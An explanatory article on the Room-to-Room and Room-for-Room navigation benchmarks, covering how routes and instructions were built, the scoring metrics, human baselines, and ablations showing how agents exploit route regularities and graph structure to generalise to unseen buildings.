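# The Room-to-Room and Room-for-Room navigation benchmarks: what they test and how their design affects reported generalisation

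## The task, the buildings and the basic scores

Vision-and-language navigation (VLN) is an artificial intelligence task in which a program, the agent, has to find its way through a building by following written instructions and looking at what is around it. Room-to-Room (R2R) and Room-for-Room (R4R) are two benchmarks for the task, fixed collections of routes and instructions on which researchers score their agents. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced R2R, with 21,567 instructions that people wrote for routes through 90 real buildings. *Stay on the Path* (2019) introduced R4R, which joins R2R routes and their instructions end to end.

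Both benchmarks keep some buildings out of training. An agent that has only memorised its training buildings should fail in the others, so researchers use scores from the unseen buildings to measure generalisation, the ability to apply a skill to cases absent from training. Whether the scores actually measure this depends on which routes the designers picked, where an agent can stand and what counts as arriving.

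### One episode

An episode is one attempt at one instruction. In an example from the R2R paper, the agent must go upstairs, walk past a piano and through an archway, turn right at the end of a hallway, and wait "by the moose antlers hanging on the wall." The agent receives the instruction and a single camera image from its starting spot, but no floor plan or picture of the goal.

It can stand only at viewpoints, the spots where a photographer once took a panorama. At each step the simulator, the software that holds the panoramas and produces the agent's view, supplies the set of viewpoints within reach:

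W(t+1) = {v(t)} ∪ {v in V : v(t) and v share a link, and v lies in P(t)}

Here v(t) is the agent's current viewpoint, V is the set of all viewpoints in the building, and P(t) is the region between the left and right edges of the camera's view. The agent can turn the camera without moving, or jump to a linked viewpoint that it is facing. The jump always succeeds, and the agent sees nothing along the way.

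The first R2R agents had six commands: turn the camera 30 degrees left, right, up or down, go forward, or stop. Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, replaced these with a panoramic action space. Their agent sees its whole surroundings as 36 views (12 headings at 3 elevations), then picks one of the open directions or stops. Nearly all later work on the benchmark adopted panoramic views. *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which each open direction has a picture, a heading and a travel distance, and the model answers with the number of its choice.

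The agent must decide for itself when it has arrived. The episode ends when it chooses to stop, and an agent that walks past its goal and stops in the next room may well have failed. Anderson and colleagues made this a requirement because they regard stopping as a sign that the agent has understood the instruction. A year later, a working group on evaluation likewise advised in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) that a run without a deliberate "done" signal should never count as a success, however close the agent came to the goal.

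### The buildings and the navigation graph

Both benchmarks use photographs from *Matterport3D* (Chang, Dai and colleagues, 2017). An operator carried a tripod through each building and set it down at points averaging 2.25 m apart across the whole walkable floor. At each point, the camera rig turned to six orientations at about eye height and took three colour pictures in each, angled slightly up, level and slightly down. The dataset contains 10,800 panoramas of 90 buildings. Most of the buildings are homes, but some are offices, hotels and churches. The average building has between two and three floors and 517 m² of floor space.

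Matterport3D also includes a 3D model of each building, through which an agent could in principle move freely. R2R uses the photographs instead because the models have holes, particularly at windows and mirrors. The photographs are realistic, but they don't allow the agent to move freely.

The navigation graph connects the viewpoints with links (edges) that represent the moves the simulator allows. To build it, Anderson and colleagues traced straight lines between pairs of viewpoints through the 3D model and linked the pairs with nothing in the way. They dropped every link longer than 5 m, then checked each graph by hand for obstacles missing from the model. The average graph has 117 viewpoints with 4.1 links each, and the simulator's project page gives a range from 8 viewpoints in the smallest building to 349 in the largest.

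Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) report in *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, from correspondence with an R2R author, that the people hand-checking the graph used their judgement to add links as well as remove them, according to whether an agent looked able to get through, small obstacles included. Some links therefore pass through places where other photographs show a closed door. This is a sensible way to make a usable graph, but it means a person has already decided where it is possible to walk in every building, including the unseen ones.

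Anderson and colleagues acknowledged biases in the collection. Most of the homes are spotless, many are luxurious, and people and animals hardly appear. The photographers tended to choose spots with a commanding view, which are not necessarily where a robot would find itself. These biases matter for generalisation because the buildings outside the training set come from the same 90. An agent that does well in them has coped with new interiors that are also tidy and photographed from good vantage points. R2R barely tests the harder case of a cluttered home with people or animals in it.

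### Four scores

Navigation error (NE) is the distance between the place where the agent stopped and the goal, along the shortest path through the graph:

NE = d(v_stop, v_goal)

Measuring distance along the path matters because an agent can be two metres from the goal with a wall in between. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses straight-line distance, which would count that agent as having arrived.

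Success rate (SR) is the share of episodes in which the agent stops less than 3 m from the goal. With N episodes, and with 1[…] equal to 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not:

SR = (1/N) Σ 1[NE_i < 3 m]

The 3 m threshold allows the agent to be off by roughly one viewpoint. Every R2R episode starts at least 5 m from its goal, so no agent succeeds by standing still. The threshold is still generous compared with the 0.4 m limit that the working group set for its own test scenarios in the Matterport3D buildings, where an agent goes to a given point or object.

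Oracle success rate (OSR) asks whether the agent came within 3 m of the goal at any moment, as if someone had been on hand to stop it at the best point:

OSR = (1/N) Σ 1[min over t of d(v_i(t), v_goal) < 3 m]

Every success is also an oracle success, so the difference between the two rates is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the right place but did not stop there. The difference can be large even in recent systems. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports that its model, which moves without the graph, has an oracle success rate of 69.0% and a success rate of 57.5% on R2R instructions in unseen buildings, a difference of 11.5 percentage points.

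Success weighted by path length (SPL), which the working group proposed as the main measure for all navigation research, reduces the credit for a success that took a detour:

SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i × ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i)

S_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and p_i is the distance the agent travelled. The "max" prevents scores above 1 when an agent stops a little short of the goal.

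Take four invented episodes, each with a shortest path of 10 m:

| Episode | Distance travelled | Closest approach to goal | Navigation error | Success | Oracle success | SPL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 m | 0 m | 0 m | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 20 m | 2 m | 2 m | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 16 m | 1 m | 6 m | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 9 m | 7 m | 8 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 4 m | 50% | 75% | 0.375 |

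Agent C reached the goal but kept walking. Agent B reached the goal by a route twice as long as necessary, which lowers its score on success weighted by path length (SPL) but not its success rate (SR).

The agent of Fried and colleagues shows why researchers wanted a measure like SPL. It drafts up to 40 candidate routes for an instruction, and a second model picks the one that the instruction describes best. The agent succeeded in 53.5% of test episodes and travelled 11.6 m on average, counting only the chosen route. For the public R2R challenge, the group had to make the search physically plausible by having the agent walk to the places it compared, and the average route grew to 1,257 m. Success stayed at 53.5% and oracle success rose to 96%, but *Tactical Rewind* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2019) lists the agent's SPL as 0.01. People following the same kind of instructions scored 0.86 on success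 and 0.76 on SPL. Ke and colleagues remark that nobody would want a household robot that searched the house so extensively before carrying out each command.

SPL penalises a detour of a given length less when the shortest path is longer, which bears directly on R2R and R4R. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points this out and concludes that SPL cannot support comparisons between datasets whose shortest paths differ much in length. For example, a successful agent that travels 4 m further than necessary scores 10/14, or 0.71, when the shortest path is 10 m, and 20/24, or 0.83, when it is 20 m. SPL also ignores which route the agent took, counting only its length. CLS, nDTW and SDTW, which were introduced with R4R or later, compare the agent's route with the one the instruction describes.

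### Four things "generalisation" can mean

The least demanding form of generalisation is following new instructions in buildings the agent trained in. R2R tests this with a validation set called val seen. Its instructions are only partly new, since they come from the same pool of writers, working to the same brief, as the training instructions. *Towards Open Environments and Instructions* (2026) describes this as a closed-set assumption, in which training and test data share one style of image and one style of instruction.

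R2R became well known for testing agents in new buildings. Its second validation set, val unseen, has new instructions in buildings absent from training, and the seen-unseen gap is an agent's score on val seen minus its score on val unseen. Agents can still differ in how much exposure they have to an unseen building before the test. The working group distinguished agents with no prior exposure from those given a recording of someone else's tour and those allowed to explore for a limited distance first, and it asked researchers to report how much exposure they had allowed. R2R's standard setting allows none. However, *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, the survey by Gu, Stefani and colleagues (2022), lists prior exploration of the test environment as one of four main families of method, and scores obtained that way don't measure how well an agent navigates a building it has never encountered.

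Route length also matters, since an agent may follow directions well for 10 m and lose its place over 40 m. *BabyWalk* (2020) reports results for an agent trained on R4R and tested on R2R, R4R and two sets that join more R2R paths, R6R and R8R. Its success rate fell from 34.1% on R2R to 27.3% on R4R, 25.5% on R6R and 23.1% on R8R. The agent did best on routes shorter than those it had trained on, so the figures reflect the difficulty of long routes as well as their unfamiliarity.

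Finally, an agent might have to move differently. Krantz and colleagues point out that the navigation graph gives an agent the layout of the walkable space, flawless travel over several metres, and exact knowledge of its own position. They rebuilt the task without them, so that the agent advances 0.25 m or turns 15 degrees at a time and can get stuck on furniture. A route that took four to six jumps on the graph now takes about 55 actions.

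A single score cannot cover all four, because an agent can improve in one respect and not in another. Fried and colleagues, for example, changed only a baseline agent's interface, replacing low-level commands with a panoramic choice among directions. Success rose from 19.9% to 31.2% on val unseen and from 40.3% to 52.1% on val seen. The gap between the two barely changed, going from 20.4 points to 20.9. The new interface made the task easier in both seen and unseen buildings, but it did not reduce the agent's drop in success in unseen ones.

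In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) kept the building fixed while changing how the agent moved. They took an agent trained on R2R to an office it had never seen, collected 111 instructions there using R2R's procedure, and scanned the office so that the agent could attempt the same instructions in the simulator and on a wheeled robot. In the simulator, the agent succeeded 55.9% of the time. On the robot, it succeeded 46.8% of the time with a map and navigation graph of the office prepared in advance. Without them, a second model had to propose places to go from camera images and laser scans, and success fell to 22.5%. The experiment covered only one office and 111 instructions, so the exact figures might not hold elsewhere. But the office was equally new to the agent in all three conditions, so an unfamiliar building cannot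 explain the drop.

Researchers who test newer robot models have begun to report different kinds of generalisation separately. *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (2026), for instance, has distinct tests for changes in what the robot sees, what the instruction refers to, the space, and the order of familiar steps. R2R allows less of this separation. Its val unseen score comes from new instructions in new buildings, over short routes on a previously checked graph, and the gap between seen and unseen scores isolates only the effect of the building. R4R lengthens the routes by joining old instructions, and its agents still jump from viewpoint to viewpoint.

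## Room-to-Room: how it was built and what the first agents scored

R2R's routes are short and direct because of the way Anderson and colleagues selected them. Using the room labels that come with the Matterport3D buildings, they drew pairs of viewpoints, a start and a goal, mostly in different rooms. For each pair they computed the shortest path through the building's navigation graph, where the weight w(e) of an edge is the straight-line distance between its two viewpoints:

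reference path = the route from v_start to v_goal with the smallest Σ w(e)

R2R includes only shortest paths between two points that are at least 5 m long and have four to six edges. From a bedroom, for example, a bathroom three edges away is too close and an attic nine edges away is too far. A kitchen five edges and 11 m away qualifies, but R2R has no instruction for a longer route to it through the dining room.

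This procedure produced 7,189 paths with an average length of about 10 m. Later papers sometimes count a path's viewpoints instead of its edges, which adds one to the count. For example, *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) reports that R2R paths have 5 to 7 steps.

R2R's first author later helped build Room-across-Room (RxR), a larger dataset in the same buildings, partly to correct these choices. *Room-Across-Room* (Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) objects that when nearly all paths have the same number of edges, an agent can learn how far to walk without reading the instructions. When every path is a shortest path, an agent can also do well by heading straight for the goal. Ku and colleagues found paths of up to 20 edges easy to describe, provided that the path made sense as a sequence of rooms, so the limits of human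 description did not force R2R's designers to use such a narrow range of lengths.

### What the writers were asked to do

Anderson and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write directions for the paths. Each worker saw a path as coloured markers in the panoramas, could look around from any point on it, and could play a fly-through of 15 to 20 seconds. The directions were for a "smart robot" starting from the same place. Workers had to assume that the robot understood language and recognised objects about as well as a typical person, but had never visited the building.

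More than 400 people, all in the United States, took part and spent about 1,600 hours on the work, or roughly four and a half minutes per instruction. Each path has three instructions, for a total of 21,567, and the average instruction is 29 words long. The vocabulary is small, at about 3,100 words, and only about 1,200 of those occur five or more times.

The three descriptions of a path can differ a lot. For one path in an office building, one writer just told the robot to leave the room, go left and enter the first room on the left. Another mentioned the hallway and gave the number of the destination, office 359. For a path from a swimming pool to an indoor bar, one writer's instructions ended at some wine bottles with grapes beside them, while another's told the robot to stop on "the circle on the ground". The circle was probably the goal marker, which the robot cannot see and writers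 were instructed not to mention.

The guidelines for workers included the line "Focus on the goal, not the path," which matters a great deal for later work. Under these guidelines, the robot did not have to follow the marked path exactly, and good directions would bring it within a few metres of the goal. Anderson and colleagues likewise judged agents on whether they ended near the goal, and chose not to score their routes.

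I think these two choices fit together.

Room-to-Room (R2R) instruction writers were free not to describe the path, so it would be unfair to penalise an agent for leaving it. Without that penalty, however, an R2R score gives no direct evidence about whether the agent followed the middle of an instruction. These design choices also affect Room-for-Room (R4R), which reuses the instructions but requires agents to follow the whole route.

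A comparison with RxR suggests that the guidelines influenced what people wrote. Ku and colleagues asked their writers to help a follower stay on the path as well as reach the goal. They analysed the instructions for 25 paths by hand. R2R instructions referred to 3.7 objects or places on average, against 8.3 for RxR instructions by US speakers. Only 8% of the R2R instructions told the follower what they should see at some point along the way, against 84% of the US speakers' instructions in RxR. The guidelines are not the only possible cause, since RxR's paths are also longer and its writers spoke their instructions aloud before transcribing them.

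### The splits

Anderson and colleagues assigned whole buildings to training, validation or test, broadly following the division that came with Matterport3D. They then set aside some instructions from the training buildings as val seen. Dividing the number of instructions by three gives the number of distinct paths:

| Split | Buildings | Instructions | Distinct paths | Paths per building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
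| Training | 61 | 14,025 | 4,675 | 77 |
| Val seen | the same 61 | 1,020 | 340 | 6 |
| Val unseen | 11 | 2,349 | 783 | 71 |
| Test | 18 | 4,173 | 1,391 | 77 |

The group withheld the test goals. Researchers upload their agents' routes to a server, which returns the scores.

*On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (Zhao, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) gives the same path counts for training and the two validation sets, but many later papers count slightly more instructions. *NavHint* (2024), for example, has 14,039 for training and 1,021 for val seen, together 15 more than the original paper. The extra ones are probably fourth instructions for a few paths, since *Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?* (2023) describes R2R as having three or four per path.

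The path counts matter because the three instructions for each path share a start, a goal and all the doorways in between, so they are not independent tests. If each path counts as one trial, a success rate of about 39% on val seen has a standard error of √(0.39 × 0.61 / 340), or 2.6 percentage points, and a rate of 22% on val unseen has a standard error of 1.5 points. The val unseen figure still understates the uncertainty, because all 783 paths come from 11 buildings. These differ greatly in size, so a few large or confusing ones could move the average noticeably.

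Val seen is also a fairly easy test. An average training building has 117 viewpoints and 77 training paths. Each path passes through about six viewpoints, which makes about 460 visits in total. The val seen paths are new, but an agent has probably visited most of their viewpoints during training.

### The first agent

The agent that Anderson and colleagues built is a sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network that takes in one sequence (here, words) and produces another (here, actions). Its first half, the encoder, reads the instruction a word at a time and produces a vector for each word. The second half, the decoder, chooses the actions. Both are LSTMs, networks that carry a memory forward from one step to the next. At step t the decoder updates its memory h′ using the current camera image and the previous action:

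h′(t) = LSTM([image(t); action(t−1)], h′(t−1))

An attention mechanism then compares this memory with the word vectors and produces c(t), a weighted average in which the words most relevant at that moment count most. The model combines c(t) with h′(t) to give a probability for each of its six commands:

p(t) = softmax(tanh(W[c(t); h′(t)]))

W is a set of learned weights, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. As the agent turns a corner, the attention weights can in principle shift from "leave the bedroom" to "go down the stairs".

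An image-recognition network trained on ordinary photographs turns each of the agent's camera views into a list of features averaged over the whole picture. These features may therefore indicate that a sofa is in view but not whether it is on the left or the right. The agent also discards every word that occurs fewer than five times across the instructions.

Anderson and colleagues trained the model in two ways. Both use the fact that the navigation graph gives the shortest path to the goal from any viewpoint, and hence a correct next action a\*(t). Both also minimise the same quantity, which is small when the model gives the correct actions high probability:

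L = −Σ log p(a\*(t))

In teacher-forcing, the agent follows the reference path throughout training, regardless of which actions it would have chosen. It learns the correct action at each point on the path but gets no practice recovering from mistakes. At test time it follows its own choices, so one wrong turn can leave it somewhere unlike anything it saw in training.

Student-forcing lets the agent make those mistakes. It samples an action from its own probabilities, goes where that action leads, and then learns the correct action from its new position. Training takes longer because the agent explores more of each building.

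During student-forcing, the "correct" action after a wrong turn is the next step on the shortest path to the goal from the agent's current position, even if that path skips the rest of the route in the instruction. This trains the agent to reach the destination, but not necessarily by the described path. Skipping part of the route doesn't lower an agent's score on R2R, because only the destination counts.

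### The first scores

Anderson and colleagues' 2017 version of the paper has lower scores for student-forcing than the version published in 2018, whose figures Fried and colleagues reproduce. Fried and colleagues also trained the same kind of agent themselves. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Agent | Val seen | Val unseen | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.9 | 16.3 | 13.2 |
| Teacher-forcing, 2017 version | 25.1 | 18.0 | – |
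| Student-forcing, 2017 version | 35.1 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Student-forcing, 2018 version | 38.6 | 21.8 | 20.4 |
| Student-forcing, Fried and colleagues' run | 40.3 | 19.9 | – |
| RPA | 42.9 | 24.6 | 25.3 |
| People | – | – | 86.4 |

The random agent faces a random direction and makes five moves forward, turning right whenever it cannot go ahead. R2R paths are four to six edges long, so the choice of five moves already uses one fact about the dataset, which makes the agent a better baseline. In the 2018 figures, student-forcing beats it by 22.7 points on val seen but only 5.5 on val unseen, so most of the advantage gained from training disappeared in new buildings.

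On val unseen, the goal is 9.48 m from the start on average. The 2017 student-forcing agent travelled 8.23 m and finished 8.15 m from the goal, only about 1.3 m closer than it began. On val seen, it started 10.19 m away and finished 6.46 m away.

A small seen-unseen gap can reflect a low score in seen buildings. In the 2017 results, teacher-forcing had a gap of 7.1 points, less than half the 15.6 points for student-forcing, but it did worse in both seen and unseen buildings. On val unseen, teacher-forcing reached the goal slightly more often, with an oracle success rate of 27.4% against 26.1%, so student-forcing's narrow lead there came from stopping in the right place more often.

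The gap also varies across the three student-forcing runs (15.6, 16.8 and 20.4 points), though no new idea accounts for the change. Fried and colleagues attribute the differences between their run and the 2018 figures to implementation details and training settings. A later paper that reports a gap two or three points smaller than a rival's therefore shows little unless its authors ran both agents under the same conditions.

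RPA, the next agent in the table, learns to predict what it will observe after an action and uses those predictions to plan. It gained 4.3 points on val seen and 2.8 on val unseen over the 2018 student-forcing results, but still failed three times out of four in new buildings.

Before submitting their agent to the test, Anderson and colleagues trained it on both validation sets as well as the training set, which raised the number of training buildings from 61 to 72. The agent still scored no higher on the test set than on val unseen. However, the random agent did worse on the test set than on val unseen, so the test paths may be harder.

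### How well people do

The human success rate of 86.4% comes from 1,390 test instructions, about a third of the test set. On average, people travelled 11.9 m, compared with 9.93 m for the shortest path, and stopped 1.61 m from the goal. Their oracle success rate was 90.2%, so in nearly a tenth of the attempts they never came within 3 m of the goal. The instructions presumably caused some of these failures.

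Other groups of people have scored below the 86.4% that researchers often treat as human performance on R2R. In *Less is More*, Wang, Montgomery and colleagues (2021) had people follow human-written instructions for the 783 val unseen paths, and 74.9% of the attempts succeeded. Zhao and colleagues collected new instructions for the 340 val seen paths, gave each to three people, and recorded a success rate of 75.1%. Their instructions averaged 54 words, nearly twice the length of R2R's, so extra detail did not raise the score to 86.4%.

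Part of the difference may come from the people who followed the instructions. Both studies also tested instructions that Fried and colleagues' model wrote for the val unseen paths. People following these succeeded 35.8% of the time in the study by Zhao and colleagues and 42.0% in the one by Wang and colleagues.

Quality control can raise a human score too. RxR's creators report 93.9% for people, but they gave an instruction to a second follower if the first one failed, commissioned a new instruction if both failed, and kept the most successful attempt. When Wang and colleagues later had people follow RxR's human instructions in unseen buildings, 78.4% of the attempts succeeded. This difference hardly mattered in 2018, when agents scored 20%, but an agent that scores 80% on R2R's val unseen could be above or below human level depending on which measurement is used.

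### What the gap was evidence for

Anderson and colleagues called the difference in scores between seen and unseen buildings their most surprising result. During training, performance in unseen buildings levelled off early while performance in the training buildings kept improving, despite two standard precautions against memorisation, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and weight decay (discouraging large weights). They suggested that the links the agent had learned between words and images might be specific to its training buildings, and concluded that the usual methods for vision-and-language benchmarks would probably not be enough.

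The evidence for poor generalisation is strong, because the gap of 16.8 points is several times larger than the sampling error and appeared in every run. The explanation is more tentative, and the authors word it that way. Moving to a new building changed the images, the layouts and the combinations of the two all at once. Later researchers tried to separate these causes.

Fried and colleagues showed early on that an agent could improve in new buildings without training in more buildings. They sampled 178,000 further routes from the training buildings, using R2R's shortest-path method, and had a model write the instructions. Adding these routes and instructions to the training data raised their student-forcing agent's score from 19.9% to 24.6% on val unseen, and from 40.3% to 46.8% on val seen.

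It is less clear what the agent learned from the extra instructions, because many of them were poor. Zhao and colleagues had people follow instructions that the same model wrote for val seen paths, in buildings it had trained on, and only 42.3% of the attempts succeeded. *Stay on the Path* notes that such instructions often begin or end sensibly but have middles that do not match the route. It interprets the improvement as a sign that R2R's scores are insensitive to whether an agent follows the instruction. That is plausible, although an instruction with a sensible beginning and end can still teach an agent something about language.

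R2R also does little to test whether agents can follow instructions written in an unfamiliar style, because the same pool of Americans wrote the instructions for every split. *A New Path* (2022) describes an agent trained with large numbers of machine-written instructions in the style of RxR. The agent succeeded in 64.8% of val unseen episodes on both datasets, although agents usually do worse on RxR's longer and more varied paths. The paper attributes the relatively weak R2R result to differences between the datasets, including instruction length, which averages 26 words in R2R and 87 in RxR, but it does not isolate the effect of style.

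People can often reach an R2R goal even when the instruction is wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested this by deliberately damaging their new instructions for the val seen paths. People still succeeded in 58.9% of attempts when direction words were swapped, such as "left" for "right", in 51.3% when objects and rooms were swapped, and in 62.6% when phrases were removed, repeated or reordered. Because people can notice errors and work around them, reaching the goal is weak evidence of having followed each step. The first R2R experiments could not show how much an agent relied on its instruction, because they did not include a trained agent that could see the building but had no instruction to read. Their only baselines were the random agent and one that always took the shortest path.

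## Agents tested without the instruction or without the images

An agent should need the instruction to know where to go and the images to find places such as a bathroom. Researchers can test this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed. If the agent still reaches many of its goals without that input, it must be relying on something else, such as a regularity in the routes.

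### Blanking one input at a time

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, ran ablations on the first R2R agent, using the code that Anderson and colleagues had released. The agent's network, M, chooses each action a(t) from four inputs:

a(t) = M(V(t), L, a(t−1); W)

V(t) is the camera image, L is the instruction, a(t−1) is the previous action, and W lists the actions currently possible (an agent facing a wall cannot go forward). To remove the image or the instruction, the group replaced it with zeros, then trained and tested the agent with the zeros in place. This kept the network the same size, so a lower score could not be due to a smaller network. Every version kept the previous action and the list of possible actions.

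The table gives success rates in per cent, with the 2018 figures for the full agent:

| Inputs | Teacher-forcing, val seen | Teacher-forcing, val unseen | Student-forcing, val seen | Student-forcing, val unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and instruction | 27.1 | 19.6 | 38.6 | 21.8 |
| Instruction only | 23.0 | 22.1 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| Images only | 21.2 | 16.6 | 30.6 | 13.3 |
| Neither | 18.5 | 17.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

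With teacher-forcing, the agent given the instruction but no images scored 22.1% in unseen buildings, compared with 19.6% for the full agent. Counting each path as one trial, that lead is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 2 points, so it is safer to conclude that the images did not help than that they did harm. Even the agent given neither input scored slightly above the random agent's 16.3%. The training routes contain simple patterns that such an agent can learn, like never turning left immediately after turning right, or going forward an average number of times.

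With student-forcing, by contrast, removing either the instruction or the images lowered scores by about 8 points in unseen buildings. Thomason and colleagues suggest that an agent that explores more during training is more likely to connect words with what it sees. The claim that an agent can do without images altogether therefore depends on the weaker of the two training methods.

The student-forcing results for the images-only agent are more revealing, I think, for anyone trying to explain the seen-unseen gap.

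The agent tested without the instruction succeeded in 30.6% of val seen episodes, nearly four-fifths of the full agent's score, but in only 13.3% of episodes in unseen buildings. This gap of 17.3 points was about as large as the full agent's 16.8, while the instruction-only agent's gap was just 1.5. Since the agent without the instruction showed a similar gap with no words to link to images, it must have learned something about the buildings themselves. Anderson and colleagues had suggested that the full agent's links between words and images might be specific to its training buildings, which may also be true.

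### Better agents without images

Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Are You Looking?*, asked whether the problem would disappear with better agents. They tested the panoramic agent of Fried and colleagues and a newer one called Self-Monitoring, both of which had recently set the best scores on R2R. They left out the extra training data and the search over candidate routes in order to compare the core networks. The "blind" versions had zeros in place of image features during both training and testing. Success rates are again in per cent:

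| Agent and training | Val seen, with images | Val seen, blind | Val unseen, with images | Val unseen, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fried and colleagues, student-forcing | 53.3 | 29.7 | 29.0 | 31.7 |
| Fried and colleagues, teacher-forcing | 40.4 | 34.1 | 29.0 | 35.2 |
| Self-Monitoring, student-forcing | 62.8 | 36.1 | 40.5 | 39.7 |
| Self-Monitoring, teacher-forcing | 44.0 | 34.3 | 32.8 | 32.2 |

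For the best agent, Self-Monitoring with student-forcing, images were worth 26.7 points in seen buildings and 0.8 in unseen ones.

A blind agent succeeds 39.7% of the time, so it is clearly doing more than guessing. It has the instruction, and the navigation graph shows which directions are open. If the instruction is to turn left at the couch and there is only one way to go left, the agent doesn't need to see the couch. It can also follow "go straight for 5 metres and stop" without seeing anything. The graph therefore provides some of the information that a robot would need its camera to get.

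In three of the four rows, the blind agent did slightly better in unseen buildings than in seen ones. This suggests that the val unseen paths are no harder to follow than the val seen paths, so harder routes are unlikely to explain the 20-point gaps for agents that receive images.

Hu and colleagues blame the small number of training buildings. With only 61, an agent may learn to connect "staircase" with one particular staircase. They replaced the image features with the names and positions of objects detected by a separate program, such as "white door". This reduced the gap between Self-Monitoring's val seen and val unseen scores from 22.3 points to 7.2, but mainly by lowering the val seen score from 62.8% to 48.8%. The val unseen score rose only about a point, to 41.6%.

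Their last experiment is good evidence that images are useful in new buildings after all. Averaging the predictions of one sighted and one blind Self-Monitoring agent gave 46.9% on val unseen. Two sighted agents together scored 43.5% and two blind ones 41.0%, so the benefit did not come simply from combining two agents. A combination of three jointly trained decoders, one using image features, one using detected objects and one using no vision, reached 51.9%. A single network trained on all the inputs had failed to make good use of the information in the images.

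### Which way the training paths usually go

Yu, Deng and colleagues (2020) propose in *Take the Scenic Route* that an agent learns action priors, the tendencies of training paths to leave a viewpoint by certain edges, which could let it reach goals without instructions. An agent that recognises a landing from its training can take the edge that most training paths took from there.

Shortest paths are likely to produce such tendencies. Many of them pass along the same hallway or staircase, while few use a link into the corner of a bedroom. To measure the effect, the group counted how often paths used each edge. For a viewpoint v and a neighbour w:

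p(w | v) = (number of times paths go from v to w) / (number of times paths leave v)

They then built a greedy agent that starts at the right viewpoint and takes the most common edge five times in a row, with no instruction, images or memory of where it has been. It succeeded in 35% of val seen episodes. An agent taking five random steps succeeded in 12%, and the agent of Fried and colleagues, which had the instruction, the images and extra training data, succeeded in 66%.

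The 35% figure measures how well an agent can do with action priors, but not how much the 66% agent relied on them. The greedy agent always knows which viewpoint it is at, whereas a normal agent has to recognise the place from its images. The counts also come from the roughly 178,000 extra shortest paths that Fried and colleagues sampled, not from R2R's 4,675 training paths. The images-only agent of Thomason and colleagues, which reached 30.6% on val seen, is better evidence that a network can learn similar priors from R2R itself.

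None of this helps in an unseen building, because the agent has no counts for it. An agent that depends on action priors will do worse there, so these priors could contribute to the seen-unseen gap.

Yu and colleagues summarise the strength of the tendency at each viewpoint with a skew factor. It divides the probability of the most common edge by the probability each edge would have if paths used them all equally. With k edges:

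skew(v) = max over w of p(w | v) / (1/k) = k × max over w of p(w | v)

Suppose a viewpoint has four edges and 100 paths leave it, 70 towards the hallway and 15, 10 and 5 by the other edges. The skew factor is 0.70 / 0.25 = 2.8. An agent that always headed for the hallway would match the path 70 times in 100, compared with about 25 for one that chose an edge at random. If the paths divided 27, 25, 25 and 23, the skew factor would be 1.08 and the counts would be almost useless as a guide. The skew factor ranges from 1 to k, the number of edges, and reaches k when every path leaves by the same edge.

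R2R's own training paths provide only three or four departures per viewpoint, and such small counts can inflate the skew factor. If two of three paths leaving a viewpoint with four edges happen to go the same way, the skew factor is already 2.7. Skew that arises by chance would not help an agent on new paths. The larger set of sampled paths gives more reliable estimates, and Yu and colleagues still found many viewpoints with high skew factors in it.

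### Machine-written directions for random walks

If shortest paths cause the problem, training on other kinds of path should reduce it, but R2R has human instructions only for shortest paths. Yu and colleagues generated instructions for other paths with a speaker, a kind of model that Fried and colleagues had introduced. A speaker writes an instruction one word at a time, based on the views along a route and the words it has already written. After training on R2R's human instructions, it can write instructions for any route through the training buildings.

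For each new route, the group picked a random starting viewpoint and sampled a path length from R2R's training data. They then moved from neighbour to neighbour at random without revisiting any viewpoint, and tried again if the route ended less than 3 m from its start. In the resulting paths, 96% of viewpoints had a skew factor close to 1.

Agents with extra data trained on it for 40,000 rounds and then on R2R for 20,000. Agents without it trained on R2R for all 60,000. The table gives success rates in per cent and gaps in percentage points:

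| Extra paths | Training | Val seen | Val unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Student-forcing | 57.1 | 27.2 | 29.9 |
| Shortest | Student-forcing | 61.6 | 29.7 | 31.9 |
| None | Teacher-forcing | 51.6 | 32.5 | 19.1 |
| Shortest | Teacher-forcing | 54.0 | 33.8 | 20.2 |
| Random walks | Teacher-forcing | 53.0 | 38.9 | 14.1 |

In their discussion, Yu and colleagues compare a gap of 31.9 points for the agent trained on shortest paths with a gap of 14.1 for the agent trained on random walks. But the two agents also differ in training method. Student-forcing relies on shortest-path corrections, which make no sense when the route is meant to wander, so the random-walk agent had to use teacher-forcing. Training the shortest-path agent with teacher-forcing on the same paths reduces its gap to 20.2 points, which accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between the two agents.

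The fair comparison is between the two teacher-forcing agents with extra data. Random walks reduced the gap in success between seen and unseen buildings from 20.2 points to 14.1, mostly by raising success in unseen buildings from 33.8% to 38.9%. The val seen score fell by only 1 point. A method that claims to help generalisation should narrow the gap this way, rather than by making the agent worse in familiar buildings.

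I would still be cautious about the explanation. The 5.1-point gain is only about twice its standard error. Besides changing the action priors, random walks take the agent to parts of the building that shortest paths rarely visit, and they make it impossible to follow a route by simply heading for the goal. Any of these changes could have helped.

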